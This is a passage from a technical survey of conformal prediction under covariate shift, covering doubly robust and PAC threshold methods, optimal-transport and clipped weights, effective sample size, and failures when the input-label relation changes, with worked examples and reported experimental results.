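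In the earlier example with two groups of patients, group B makes up 20% of the source and 80% of the target. The threshold misses 2.5% of labels in A and 15% in B, so the target miscoverage is 12.5%. Suppose the source-versus-target classifier gives weights of 0.5 for A and 3 for B instead of the correct 0.25 and 4, and the miss model estimates miss probabilities of 3% for A and 12% for B. The unlabeled target inputs have the correct mix of groups.

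| Method | Calculation | Estimated miscoverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 0.8 × 0.5 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 3 × 15% | 10.0% |
| Miss model alone | 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 12% | 10.2% |
| Both combined | 10.2% + 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.5%) + 0.2 × 3 × 3% | 11.8% |

The combined estimate is 0.7 points too low, compared with 2.5 and 2.3 points for the separate estimates. Combining them can also increase the error. If the weight for A were correct, the weight for B were 10 instead of 4, and the miss model gave 2.5% for A and 5% for B, the combined estimate would be 12 points too high, while the miss model alone would be 8 points too low. Large errors in both estimates are most likely at inputs that are rare under the source, where there is little data to fit either one.

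### From the estimate to a threshold

Yang and colleagues choose the smallest threshold for which the estimated miscoverage is at most α. With n source examples and m target inputs Z₁, …, Z_m set aside for calibration, this is the smallest t that satisfies

(1/m) Σ μ̂_t(Zⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(Xᵢ) × (1{Sᵢ > t} − μ̂_t(Xᵢ)) ≤ α.

The paper writes this condition in terms of covered labels instead of misses, but the solution is the same. Its safest version splits the data into three parts, one to train the prediction model, one to fit ŵ and μ̂, and one to set the threshold. All new inputs share one threshold, so an input's large weight cannot make its own prediction set infinite, as it can in weighted conformal prediction.

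The theorem requires independent observations, bounded estimates, and a miss model whose probabilities do not rise as the threshold rises. The coverage shortfall is then at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the product of the root-mean-square errors of ŵ and μ̂, and the second is inversely proportional to the square root of the calibration sample size. Both terms go to zero as the calibration sample grows if either estimate converges to the truth. Lei and Candès had proved a weaker guarantee for scores based on estimated quantiles, with a coverage error of the order of the smaller of two errors. If both errors are 0.1, the smaller is 0.1 but the product is 0.01. A user cannot compute the shortfall for a given data set, because the true functions and a constant in the bound are unknown.

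With this threshold, coverage for a single calibration sample may often be slightly below 1 − α. Qiu and colleagues instead add a safety margin.

1. Fix a list of thresholds, and split all the source and target data into folds.
2. For each fold, fit ŵ and μ̂_t on the other folds, with a separate μ̂_t for every threshold.
3. Compute M(t) on each fold and average the results.
4. Estimate the standard error of this average and add a multiple of it to M(t), which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05.
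5. Go through the thresholds from the largest to the smallest for as long as this upper limit stays below α, and use the last one that passes.

PredSet-1Step is named for the single correction it makes to the miss model's estimate. It is asymptotically PAC, which means that its miscoverage is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ minus an error that vanishes as the sample grows. The large-sample variance of its estimate is the smallest that any regular estimator can have without further assumptions. A version based on rejection sampling has a strictly larger variance.

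This guarantee requires more than Yang and colleagues' guarantee. The true and estimated ratios must be bounded, both ŵ and μ̂ must converge to the truth, and the product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, which holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). If only one estimate converges, M(t) still approaches the true miscoverage, but the standard error generally no longer gives a valid margin. One exception is when the study design determines the probability that an input comes from the source.

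The sample may also have to be very large. In the bound by Qiu and colleagues, the error in the confidence level is typically of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two estimation errors. If each estimation error shrinks like n^(−1/3), as in a one-dimensional example in the paper, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/12), and halving it would take 4,096 times as much data. Qiu and colleagues think the bound can be improved, so the method may perform better than the bound suggests.

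### Simulations and a study of HIV risk

Qiu and colleagues tested their method in 2022 on simulated data with three labels and 20 inputs, two of which shifted. The largest true weight was 4, and both α and δ were 0.05. They generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes, from 500 to 4,000 observations, with about half of them from each population.

The one-step method performed reasonably well with 2,000 or more observations. Using only the weights or only the miss model kept miscoverage below 5% in fewer than 90% of data sets, even at the largest size. The unadjusted counting rule got worse as the sample grew, because its safety margin shrank while the effect of the shift did not. Rejection sampling with the same kind of correction did worse than all of these at sizes up to 2,000. In a simulation without a shift, the unadjusted rule did best, as expected, and the one-step method did nearly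 as well.

The researchers also applied the method to a South African study that recorded which participants became infected with HIV between 2004 and 2011. The source population lived in urban and rural communities and the target population in peri-urban ones. To create a severe shift, the researchers kept only target communities where less than 15% of people with HIV received antiretroviral treatment. They calibrated on 1,418 participants from each population and hid the target outcomes until the evaluation. Coverage was 96.0% for the one-step method and 91.9% for the unadjusted rule, compared with the desired level of at least 95%.

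When the target population included all peri-urban communities, coverage was 94.1% for the one-step method (95% confidence interval 93.4% to 94.7%) and 93.0% for the other. The one-step method's coverage was therefore probably below the target level. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the risk of infection given the recorded inputs may have differed between the populations. Combining two models does not protect against such a difference, because both formulas for the miscoverage assume that this risk is the same.

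Yang and colleagues ran 500 simulations with four normal inputs, 2,000 observations and a 90% target. With three splits, their method had 90% coverage and a mean interval width of 3.30. The shortest possible 90% intervals have width 3.29, because the labels had normal noise with variance 1. However, the label was a linear function of the inputs plus this noise, and the researchers fitted a linear model, so the prediction errors had nearly the same distribution at every input. An unweighted threshold would therefore also have given about 90% coverage. The simulation shows that the method's intervals are barely wider than necessary in this case, but it hardly tests whether the method can correct for a shift.

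On the airfoil data, where an artificial rule determined which labels were hidden, the version without data splitting had 94% coverage. Weighted conformal prediction had over 97% coverage in these experiments, but its intervals were infinite for more than half of the predictions on the simulated data and more than 90% on the airfoil data.

### Coverage over a chosen class of shifts

The user can also avoid estimating the ratio by asking for coverage under a class of shifts. In 2023, Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a method that does this by replacing the single threshold with a function h(x), chosen from a class of functions that is closed under addition and scaling. The sets have the right coverage under Q if the true ratio w belongs to this class.

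The method fits h by quantile regression, which minimises the average pinball loss. The loss is (1 − α)u for a score that is u above h(x) and αu for a score that is u below it. The condition for a minimum connects this loss to coverage.

1. Add a small multiple ε of any function f in the class to h. Where the score is above h(x), the cost falls by (1 − α)εf(x), and where it is below, the cost rises by αεf(x).
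2. At the minimum these changes balance on average, which gives E_P[ f(X) × (1{S > h(X)} − α) ] = 0.
3. If f is the density ratio w, the left-hand side is the miscoverage under Q minus α. The miscoverage under Q is therefore exactly α.

If the class contains only constants, this is ordinary calibration with one threshold. If it contains all functions that are constant within each of two patient groups, each group gets its own threshold, and coverage is right for any mix of the groups. To get a guarantee for finite samples, Gibbs and colleagues include the new input and a candidate score in the regression, so that all n + 1 examples are treated the same way. For a class with finitely many parameters, this gives coverage of at least 1 − α for every shift in the class, averaged over calibration samples.

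The user must choose the class instead of estimating the ratio. A small class may not contain the actual shift, while a large one requires more calibration data and gives larger prediction sets. The method must also fit a new threshold for each test input. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, tested it with a flexible class of bell-shaped functions. On iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap wildlife photographs, coverage was 67.7% against a 90% target, lower than with no correction. They suggest that the class did not fit the shift or that the very uneven species frequencies interfered with the fitting.

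### Quantile regression with a penalty for the ratio

Likelihood-ratio regularized quantile regression, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2025, also fits a threshold function h(x), but uses unlabeled target inputs to direct the fit towards the shift that actually occurred. It chooses h and a number β to minimise

E_P[ pinball loss of h ] + λ E_P[ (βh(X) − w(X))² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As in least-squares importance fitting, expanding the square removes the unknown ratio. Apart from a constant, the penalty equals λ(β² E_P[h(X)²] − 2β E_Q[h(X)]), so there is no separate ratio estimate to insert into a weighted quantile.

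The effect on coverage is easiest to see with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains w.

1. Changing h slightly in the direction of w must leave the objective unchanged at the minimum. This gives a miscoverage under Q of α + 2λβ E_P[w × (βh − w)].
2. Changing β must also leave it unchanged, so E_P[h × (βh − w)] = 0. It follows that E_P[w × (βh − w)] = −E_P[(βh − w)²].
3. The miscoverage under Q is therefore α − 2λβ E_P[ (βh(X) − w(X))² ].

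The best β is E_Q[h(X)]/E_P[h(X)²], which is positive if the average threshold under the target is positive. The miscoverage is then at most α, and a poor match between βh and w makes the sets more conservative instead of invalid. With λ = 0, the method is plain quantile regression, which protects against every shift in the class but can overfit if the class is large. The penalty pulls h towards a multiple of w, the density ratio for the actual shift.

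Joshi and colleagues prove that, with finite data, their method achieves the desired coverage up to an error term. If w is outside the class, step 1 no longer applies to w itself, and the result depends on how well the class approximates w. The method thus avoids estimating w separately for high-dimensional inputs, but it still requires a class that can represent w.

### Weights learned by optimal transport

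Correia and Louizos choose calibration weights using scores instead of inputs. The true label of a target image is unknown, but a classifier gives a score for every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. These bounds limit the possible distributions of true-label scores under the target distribution.

For a score s, let L(s) be the share of target images whose lowest label score is at most s, and U(s) the share whose highest label score is at most s. If F_Q(s) is the unknown share of true scores at or below s, then U(s) ≤ F_Q(s) ≤ L(s). Let F(s) be the weighted share of calibration scores at or below s. Averaging the two triangle inequalities that go through U and L gives

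|F − F_Q| ≤ ½ ( |F − U| + |F − L| + L − U ).

The method adjusts the weights to minimise the average of the right-hand side over the calibration scores. This average is an upper bound on the total coverage gap, which is the mean difference between source and target coverage over α from 0 to 1. An alternative version minimises the area between the distribution functions. This area is the Wasserstein distance used in optimal transport, the least total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

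The bound does not identify the correct weights, because its right-hand side equals L − U for every F between U and L. For example, if L is 95% and U is 5% at some score, the right-hand side is ½(75 + 15 + 90) = 90 points when F is 80%, and ½(65 + 25 + 90) = 90 points when F is 70%. Minimising the right-hand side can correct weights that put F outside these limits, but is little help in choosing among weights that put F inside them.

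Correia and Louizos therefore also use a narrower pair of distributions. They get the lower scores by drawing each image's label from the classifier's predicted probabilities, and the higher scores by drawing it uniformly at random. They found that the true scores usually lay between the two, but this can fail if the classifier is underconfident, because the true labels then tend to have lower scores than labels drawn from its predictions.

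They tested both versions on iWildCam and on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The calibration set had 300 labeled source images, and the weights also used 300 unlabeled target images. The table gives average coverage at a 90% target and the average number of labels per set. The row for target labels shows the best achievable result.

| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
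|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6%, 24 | 78.7%, 3 | 58.7%, 3 | 29.8%, 3 |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3%, 26 | 84.0%, 5 | 71.7%, 13 | 48.2%, 29 |
| Class of shifts (Gibbs and colleagues) | 67.7%, 110 | 88.9%, 549 | 85.6%, 636 | 84.9%, 754 |
| Transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2%, 38 | 92.7%, 18 | 89.4%, 72 | 74.7%, 151 |
| Transport, random labels | 88.2%, 46 | 94.8%, 29 | 93.5%, 123 | 84.0%, 266 |
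| Target labels available | 90.0%, 52 | 89.8%, 11 | 89.9%, 80 | 89.7%, 339 |

Transport weights recovered much more coverage than an estimated density ratio in every column. But at the highest severity, both versions fell short of 90%, and coverage had standard deviations of 12 to 15 points. At the lowest severity, the random-label version gave too much coverage, with sets nearly three times as large as necessary. Correia and Louizos warn that their weights can be worse than no correction when there is little or no shift, and advise users to check for a shift first.

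A simpler heuristic adjusts the threshold according to the entropy of the classifier's predictions on target images. It gave higher coverage than either transport version in all four columns. When the researchers also changed the label frequencies, the heuristic's coverage at the highest severity fell from 86.1% to 31.2%, while the random-label version's stayed at about 84%.

Transport weights do not require a density ratio or even covariate shift, but they do not guarantee that coverage reaches 1 − α. The bound applies to the average gap over all miscoverage levels, so the gap at α = 0.1 can be larger, and in the example above the limit was 90 points.

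## How wide the sets become under strong shift, and what clipping changes

Prediction sets can be large after a covariate shift for three reasons. The model may be less accurate on the target, so true labels have higher scores. Few calibration examples may resemble the target, which makes the threshold erratic and, for some inputs, infinite. PAC methods also add a safety margin.

Suppose a model's prediction errors are normal with standard deviation 1 under the source and 2 under the target. An interval with 90% coverage extends 1.64 on either side of the prediction under the source and 3.29 under the target. With a single threshold, this increase is unavoidable, however much calibration data there is. Adding a safety margin of 4 percentage points to the coverage level raises the target half-width to 3.76. If the weighted calibration set is equivalent to only 18 unweighted examples, coverage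 has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the intervals can be much narrower or wider than they should be.

More calibration data reduces the second and third effects, but only a better model reduces the first. The first effect dominated on the Infograph images in Park and colleagues' experiments, because even weighted conformal prediction, which has no safety margin, produced sets containing almost half of the labels.

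### Effective sample size

If quantities a₁, …, aₙ are independent and have the same variance v, their weighted average has variance v × Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of m such quantities has variance v/m. The two are equal when m is

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which is the effective sample size. The weights average one under P, so in large samples it is close to n/K², where K² is the mean squared weight.

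The formula treats the weights as unrelated to the scores. In the rare-subgroup example with 5,000 calibration examples, K² is 1.20 and the effective sample size is about 4,200. But if the prediction sets miss mainly subgroup members, coverage varies as much as it would with about 1,000 unweighted examples.

The effective sample size can fall quickly when the mean of normal inputs shifts. Suppose the inputs have independent coordinates with variance 1, and the mean moves by a vector μ of length d.

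1. The density ratio is w(x) = exp(μ·x − d²/2), so its square is exp(2μ·x − d²).
2. Under the source, μ·x is normal with mean 0 and variance d², so the mean of exp(2μ·x) is exp(2d²).
3. Therefore K² = exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²), and the effective sample size is about n × exp(−d²).

The last column of the table gives the share of target inputs whose weighted conformal prediction sets contain every label at a 90% coverage target. These are the inputs with weights above 111, assuming the 1,000 calibration weights add up to 1,000.

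| d | K² | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Target inputs with every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 55 | 18 | 9% |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.1 | 47% |

At d = 3, an effective size of 100 would require about 810,000 calibration examples. Such a shift can be hard to notice because d combines the changes in all the inputs. If each of 100 inputs moves by 0.3 standard deviations, d is 3, but a histogram of any single input would look almost the same before and after the shift.

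### Regions that the calibration sample misses

The effective sample size computed from a sample is never below 1, so it is too high when the population value is 0.1. It can also be much too high for less extreme shifts. In the normal example, half of K² comes from inputs that lie more than 2d from the source mean in the direction of the shift. For d = 2, only about one source input in 30,000 lies that far out, beyond 4 standard deviations. A calibration set of 1,000 usually contains none of these inputs, so the computed value is usually well above 18.

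The error is larger when the sample misses a whole group. Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source, and the target consists of 80% source population and 20% additional subgroup members. The weight is about 401 in the subgroup and 0.8 elsewhere. The probability that a calibration set of 1,000 contains no subgroup members is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. When that happens, all the calibration weights are equal and the formula gives 1,000, the highest possible value, while the population value n/K² is about 12.

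Unlabeled target inputs give a better estimate of K², because K² is also the mean of w(X) under the target. Here, a fifth of the target inputs have weight 401, so the average weight over a target sample is about 81. Dividing 1,000 by 81 gives the correct value of 12. In the normal example with d = 2, inputs beyond 4 standard deviations make up 2.3% of the target, so a moderately sized target sample includes some. This estimate is reliable only if the weights at those inputs are accurate, and weights are hard to estimate where the source has no data.

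### How often the sets are unbounded

Weighted conformal prediction keeps its marginal guarantee under strong shift by including every label whenever the new input's share of the total weight exceeds α. *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens. It also measures coverage among the bounded intervals only, since an unbounded interval contains the true label but is uninformative.

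In their simulation, the target input was normal with mean 0 and variance 9. The source input had mean −3 or 3 and variance 1 or 4. The results below are from 5,000 repetitions with 100 calibration examples, known weights and a 90% coverage target.

| Source | Overall coverage | Bounded intervals | Coverage of bounded intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean −3, variance 1 | 94.8% | 41.2% | 87.5% |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 94.8% | 39.7% | 86.9% |
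| Mean −3, variance 4 | 91.5% | 73.3% | 88.4% |
| Mean 3, variance 4 | 91.8% | 72.5% | 88.6% |

Overall coverage was above 90% in every row, but coverage among the bounded intervals was below 90%. Only bounded intervals can miss the label, and the overall guarantee allows misses with probability up to α. The miscoverage rate among bounded intervals can therefore be as high as α divided by the probability that an interval is bounded. In the first row this limit is 0.1/0.412, or 24%, and the actual rate was 12.5%. A doctor who uses only the bounded intervals therefore has a weaker guarantee than the stated 90%.

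Ying and colleagues propose two remedies for users with labeled data from several sources. Both assume that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in every source and in the target.

The first, selective Bonferroni, uses unlabeled inputs to choose k sources that together give bounded intervals for as many target inputs as possible. It then computes an interval from each chosen source with miscoverage α/k and intersects the intervals. The probability that any of the k intervals misses the label is at most α, and the intersection is bounded if at least one of them is. However, dividing α by k makes each interval more likely to be unbounded. With k = 3 and 90% target coverage, this happens once the new input's share exceeds 3.3% instead of 10%.

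The second remedy pools all the calibration sets and computes weights relative to the mixture of sources. A weight is then large only where the target input is rare in every source. In the simulation above, the sources centred at −3 and 3 cover opposite sides of the target. The number of examples from each source is fixed, so the pooled examples are not quite independent draws from the mixture. This lowers the coverage guarantee by a total variation distance that is generally hard to compute.

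Another simulation used ten input variables, two to ten sources, and estimated density ratios. The table shows the results for strongly correlated inputs.

| Method | Overall coverage | Bounded intervals | Coverage of bounded intervals | Mean length of bounded intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Bonferroni, one source | 96.0% | 53.6% | 92.6% | 0.446 |
| Selective Bonferroni, up to three sources | 98.0% | 44.4% | 95.5% | 0.515 |
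| Pooling | 91.4% | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.400 |
| Shortest interval from any source | 92.6% | 83.2% | 91.2% | 0.417 |

Pooling worked best. Adding sources to selective Bonferroni made bounded intervals rarer. Choosing the shortest interval has no coverage guarantee, because the choice favours intervals that are too short by chance. Its results in the table look acceptable, but its coverage was 84.9% when the inputs were only weakly correlated.

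A hospital with only one source can use neither pooling nor an intersection. It can instead collect more source data, get some target labels, or decline to predict on the affected inputs.

### A lower bound for any common threshold

Better calibration methods can reduce the safety margin only so far. The preprint *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* proves this for every rule that applies one threshold to all inputs, even if the rule knows the density ratio and uses random numbers. If n is at least B²/(4αK²), there is a distribution of scores for which, with probability at least 1/4, the miscoverage differs from α by at least

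(1/(4√2)) × √(K²α(1 − α)/n).

The proof constructs two cases that the calibration data can hardly distinguish. In outline, it goes as follows.

1. Start with scores for which some threshold has miscoverage α under the target. To get the second case, at each input x, move a small probability ε × w(x) from scores just below this threshold to scores just above it.
2. Under the target, this raises the threshold's miscoverage by ε × E_Q[w(X)] = εK².
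3. Under the source, the mean squared change is ε²K². The n calibration examples cannot reliably reveal it as long as nε²K² is below roughly α(1 − α).
4. The largest such ε is √(α(1 − α)/(nK²)), which changes the target miscoverage by √(K²α(1 − α)/n). A rule that cannot tell the two cases apart must be wrong by about that much in at least one of them, up to a constant factor.

A PAC rule's error has to be excess coverage. If the rule meets the PAC requirement in both cases with δ ≤ 1/4, then in one of them it over-covers by at least the stated amount for at least a fraction 1/2 − δ of calibration samples.

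At the dermatology clinic, with 2,000 images, K² = 5.3 and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.27 percentage points. Rejection sampling permits a miss rate of 6% there, 4 points below the tolerated 10%, so the bound leaves a lot of room for improvement. It shows that any common threshold must be more conservative when K² increases, at least for some models. It does not generally cover thresholds that vary with the input.

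### When the chi-squared divergence is infinite

Coverage errors shrink like 1/√n only if K², and with it the chi-squared divergence, is finite. Let F be the target probability of a score at or below t. The proof in the preprint *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* starts from the error that each calibration example contributes to the weighted score distribution at t, which is w(X) × (1{S ≤ t} − F). The absolute value of the second factor is at least the smaller of F and 1 − F, so the contribution has infinite variance whenever K² is infinite.

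Ordinary-looking shifts can make K² infinite. For two normal distributions, K² is finite only if the target variance is less than twice the source variance. In the first simulation by Ying and colleagues, the target variance was 9 and the source variance was 1 or 4, so K² was infinite in every row of the table.

Convergence is then slower. Suppose the source probability of a weight above t falls like t⁻ᵖ, with p between 1 and 2, and that among the largest weights, the scores are unrelated to weight size. The preprint shows that the coverage error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/p)), up to slowly varying factors. For the sources with variance 1, p is 9/8, so the rate is n^(−1/9). Halving the error would take about 500 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate.

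The errors are also skewed. If the prediction sets usually contain the labels of the most heavily weighted examples, one exceptionally heavy example can lower the threshold sharply, so the rare large errors are under-coverage. They are over-coverage if the sets usually miss those labels. Safety margins based on a normal approximation are invalid in both cases.

### Clipping the weights

A single heavily weighted example can sharply reduce coverage even when the weights are known and bounded. Suppose that one source patient in 200,000 belongs to a subgroup, and that the target consists of 95% source population and 5% additional subgroup members. The weight is about 10,000 in the subgroup and 0.95 elsewhere. With 1,000 calibration examples, there is a 0.5% chance that one of them is a subgroup member, and this example would hold 91% of the calibration weight. If the subgroup is much easier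 to predict than other inputs, the 90% threshold falls to this example's low score, and coverage drops to about 5%. The marginal guarantee still holds because most other calibration sets give more coverage than necessary.

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit c by c. With c = 5, the subgroup member in the example would hold 0.5% of the calibration weight and hardly affect the threshold. The drawback is that the clipped weights describe a different target distribution, in which the clipped inputs are too rare. The total variation distance between this distribution and Q is at most the average weight removed,

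r = E_P[ max(w(X) − c, 0) ] = 1 − E_P[ min(w(X), c) ].

Coverage under Q is therefore at most r below coverage under the clipped distribution, so the user raises the target level from 1 − α to 1 − α + r. For a PAC guarantee, the user computes the margin γ for the rescaled clipped weights, with α − r in place of α, and takes the weighted quantile at level 1 − α + r + γ. If this level reaches 1, the set must contain every label. The user can choose the clipping limit from separate unlabeled inputs, before anyone looks at the calibration labels, without affecting the guarantee.

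How much clipping helps depends on the shape of the shift. The table shows its effect with 1,000 calibration examples for the earlier normal shifts and for an example from *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, preprint, May 2026). In that example, the source input is uniform between 0 and 1 and the ratio is w(x) = 1/(2√x), so K² is infinite, but r is only 1/(4c).

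| Shift | Limit c | Rise in the target level (r) | Effective size before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, d = 1 | 10 | 1.0 point | 368 | 408 |
| Normal, d = 2 | 100 | 4.8 points | 18 | 50 |
| Normal, d = 3 | 5,000 | 5.5 points | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| w(x) = 1/(2√x) | 10 | 2.5 points | 0 | 544 |

Clipping works very well in the last row because the extreme weights belong to a small part of the target. In the normal shift with d = 3, most of the target lies where the source has few inputs, so any clipping limit low enough to leave a useful effective sample size would remove more weight than a 10% error allowance permits.

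### Clipping in the rare-subgroup example

The rare subgroup in the example from the PAC analysis of the weighted quantile has weight 21 and makes up 1% of the target. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* compares two limits for this shift.

| Limit | Bias | Largest weight after rescaling | Miscoverage left for the threshold (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
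| none | 0 | 21 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 5.0 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 0.040 |

Clipping at 5 already causes most of the bias, because it cuts the subgroup's weight from 21 to 5. Clipping at 1 adds only another 0.2 points and makes the weights almost equal.

The preprint also chooses the best limit for each method and sample size, and compares the resulting intervals. The table gives the increase in median width over the weighted quantile without a margin, for α = δ = 0.05. The limit is in brackets.

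| n | Weighted quantile, unclipped | Weighted quantile, clipped | Rejection sampling, unclipped | Rejection sampling, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19.2% | 13.5% (5) | 36.8% | 11.8% (1) |
| 5,000 | 10.4% | 9.5% (10) | 18.4% | 9.3% (1) |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | no clipping | 7.8% | no clipping |

The best clipping limit rises with more data, because the safety margin shrinks while the bias from clipping stays the same. Clipping helps rejection sampling far more than the weighted quantile. Clipping at 1 lets rejection sampling keep about 99% of the calibration examples instead of 5%, whereas the weighted quantile's margin depends only weakly on the largest weight.

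Clipping also helps rejection sampling more than the weighted quantile under a normal shift with d = 1, truncated so that the largest weight is 33. With 2,000 examples, clipping at 10 reduces the extra width of rejection sampling from 75% to 28%, while the best clipping limit for the weighted quantile reduces its extra width only from 40% to 38%.

### Fitting a clipped ratio

These results assume the user knows the ratio before clipping it. If the user estimates the ratio, clipping it after fitting can be too late. Wang and Goel show this for least-squares importance fitting, which minimises the source average of r(x)²/2 minus the target average of r(x).

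In the rare-subgroup example, suppose the user fits the ratio on 1,000 source and 1,000 target inputs. The source sample has a 61% chance of containing no subgroup members, while the target sample contains about ten.

1. Since the source sample has no subgroup members, a larger subgroup weight adds nothing to the squared term.
2. A larger subgroup weight does increase the target average, which lowers the objective.
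3. If the weights must average one under the source, the fit therefore gives the subgroup the largest possible weight, 1/0.0005 = 2,000, and everyone else a weight of zero.

Clipping the subgroup's weight to 5 after fitting would leave everyone else's weight at zero. Wang and Goel instead clip every candidate function before fitting. Raising the subgroup's weight above 5 then no longer improves the objective, so fitting the other weight to the rest of the data gives about 0.99. The resulting weights are almost exactly the true ratio clipped at 5.

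Their full procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a class of possible ratios and clip each of them at c.
2. Find the clipped function ŵ that minimises the least-squares objective on unlabeled source and target inputs.
3. Estimate the bias as one minus the average of ŵ over additional source inputs.
4. Take the weighted quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − α plus the estimated bias plus 5ε, where ε is an allowance for estimation error.

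If the class contains the true ratio, the scores have a continuous distribution and the samples are large enough, then with high probability the resulting rule's coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2r + 12ε. The required sample sizes depend on c, ε, the failure probability and the complexity of the class, but not on K², so the guarantee also applies when K² is infinite. When r and ε are small, the upper limit means that the rule cannot achieve its coverage by including every label.

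However, the constants in the proof require an impractical number of labeled calibration examples, about 35 million for c = 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. A few thousand are enough for the margins in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* when the clipped ratio is already known. If the class does not contain the true ratio, coverage can fall below the target by an amount that the user cannot estimate. Fitting the ratio is easy for groups, where the solution is the ratio of observed shares, clipped at c. It can be hard for linear functions of the features, because clipping makes the problem nonconvex.

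Choosing c by cross-validation is unreliable because the objective contains squared weights, so a few inputs can determine the result. Wang and Goel suggest adding a penalty that grows with c and shrinks with the sample size. In a simulation with normal inputs, one penalty strength worked well for samples of 50 to 500, although the best c changed.

### Experiments with clipped fitting

Wang and Goel tested the method on synthetic data with 100 normally distributed inputs, 600 examples and an 80% coverage target. They shifted the mean of one input by 0 to 2 and ran 30 trials per setting. Coverage varied much less across trials with clipped weights than with unclipped ones. The unweighted method was also stable, but its coverage fell further below the target as the shift grew. Lower clipping limits, within the range from 2.5 to 20, made coverage vary less but slightly reduced its average.

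The iWildCam experiment used camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species. Each of 30 trials drew 20 camera locations from the training data and 20 new ones, and the target coverage was again 80%. Unweighted prediction sets fell clearly short of the target on average. Unclipped weights, clipped weights and likelihood-ratio regularized quantile regression all averaged close to 80%, and clipped weights gave the most consistent coverage. But when the clipping limit rose to 40 or 80, the clipped method fell well short of the target. The experiment measured only coverage, so it does not show whether clipping made the sets smaller.

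A third experiment, on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, did compare set sizes. Each of its four shifts split the communities by the population share of one racial group. For the shifts in Hispanic and Asian population, clipped weights gave average coverage near 80% with little variation, while coverage with unclipped weights varied widely. Clipping the weights at 5 gave some of the smallest sets.

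For the shift in Black population, only the unclipped method and clipping with a high limit avoided severe under-coverage. Wang and Goel suggest that their class of ratios did not fit this shift. The correction for clipping was probably also too small, since higher limits avoided the problem. The correction can be too small when the fitted ratio underestimates how much weight clipping removes.

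## When the relation between inputs and labels also changes

Weighted conformal prediction and the PAC constructions assume that the distribution of the label given the input is the same under P and Q. If that is false, coverage can fall far below its target, and the unlabeled target inputs cannot be used to detect the problem.

### Two clinics with the same images

Suppose a classifier labels skin lesions "benign" or "melanoma". The diagnosis is clear on 80% of the source images and 60% of a new clinic's images, and the rest show borderline moles. The weights are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for clear images and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for borderline ones. Suppose also that, at the weighted threshold for 90% coverage, every image's prediction set contains one label, and that this label is "benign" for borderline moles.

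Under the source's diagnostic standard, 22% of borderline moles are melanomas. The new clinic may use the same standard or a broader one, under which 72% are.

| Images | Share at the new clinic | Weight | Missed, same standard | Missed, broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |
| Borderline | 40% | 2 | 22% | 72% |
| All | 100% | | 10% | 30% |

Coverage is 90% in one case and 70% in the other. Both cases have the same labeled source data, new images and correct weights, so any method that uses only these produces the same sets in both. More unlabeled images would not help, nor would a PAC margin or a model of the misses, since the last two rely on source labels. Both cases would also pass the balance checks that Choi proposes.

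### Causes of a changed relation

The relation between inputs and labels can change because a revised diagnostic standard alters the label directly, or because a new measuring device alters what the input means. Suppose a laboratory replaces an analyser with one that reads 10% higher, while its patients stay the same. A given reading now belongs to a patient with a lower true value, so the risk associated with that reading has changed. The recorded inputs have also shifted upwards, so a source-versus-target classifier will give more weight to source patients with high readings. Reweighting then corrects for a change in the patients that never happened. Dividing the new readings by 1.1 would solve the problem.

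An unrecorded variable can have the same effect. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) describes a hospital that gives a drug only to patients who were in critical condition on admission, but does not record that condition. Treated patients then tend to die sooner than other patients with the same recorded features would if given the drug. Weights based on the recorded features cannot correct this difference.

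### Low coverage in some classes

Marginal coverage is the average of the coverage in each class, weighted by how common the class is. If melanomas make up 2% of cases, the sets could miss all of them while lowering marginal coverage by only 2 percentage points. Under covariate shift, the user can prevent this with a separate weighted threshold for each class, given enough calibration examples. If the relation between inputs and labels changes in an unknown way, the user cannot find the right class thresholds without target labels.

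Han, Qu and colleagues prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (preprint, July 2026) and calculate what is needed to be safe anyway. Their construction works as follows in the melanoma case.

1. Suppose 5% of the new images are melanomas that the model recognises, and another 20% look like ordinary moles, so "melanoma" has a high score on them.
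2. In one world, none of the ordinary-looking lesions are melanomas. In the other, all of them are. The source data and the new images are the same in both.
3. In the second world, 80% of all melanomas look ordinary. A rule that covers 90% of melanomas must therefore include "melanoma" for at least 70/80, or 87.5%, of the ordinary-looking images.
4. The rule cannot tell the worlds apart, so it includes the label just as often in the first world, where it is never correct. This adds 0.2 × 87.5% = 0.175 unnecessary labels to the average set.

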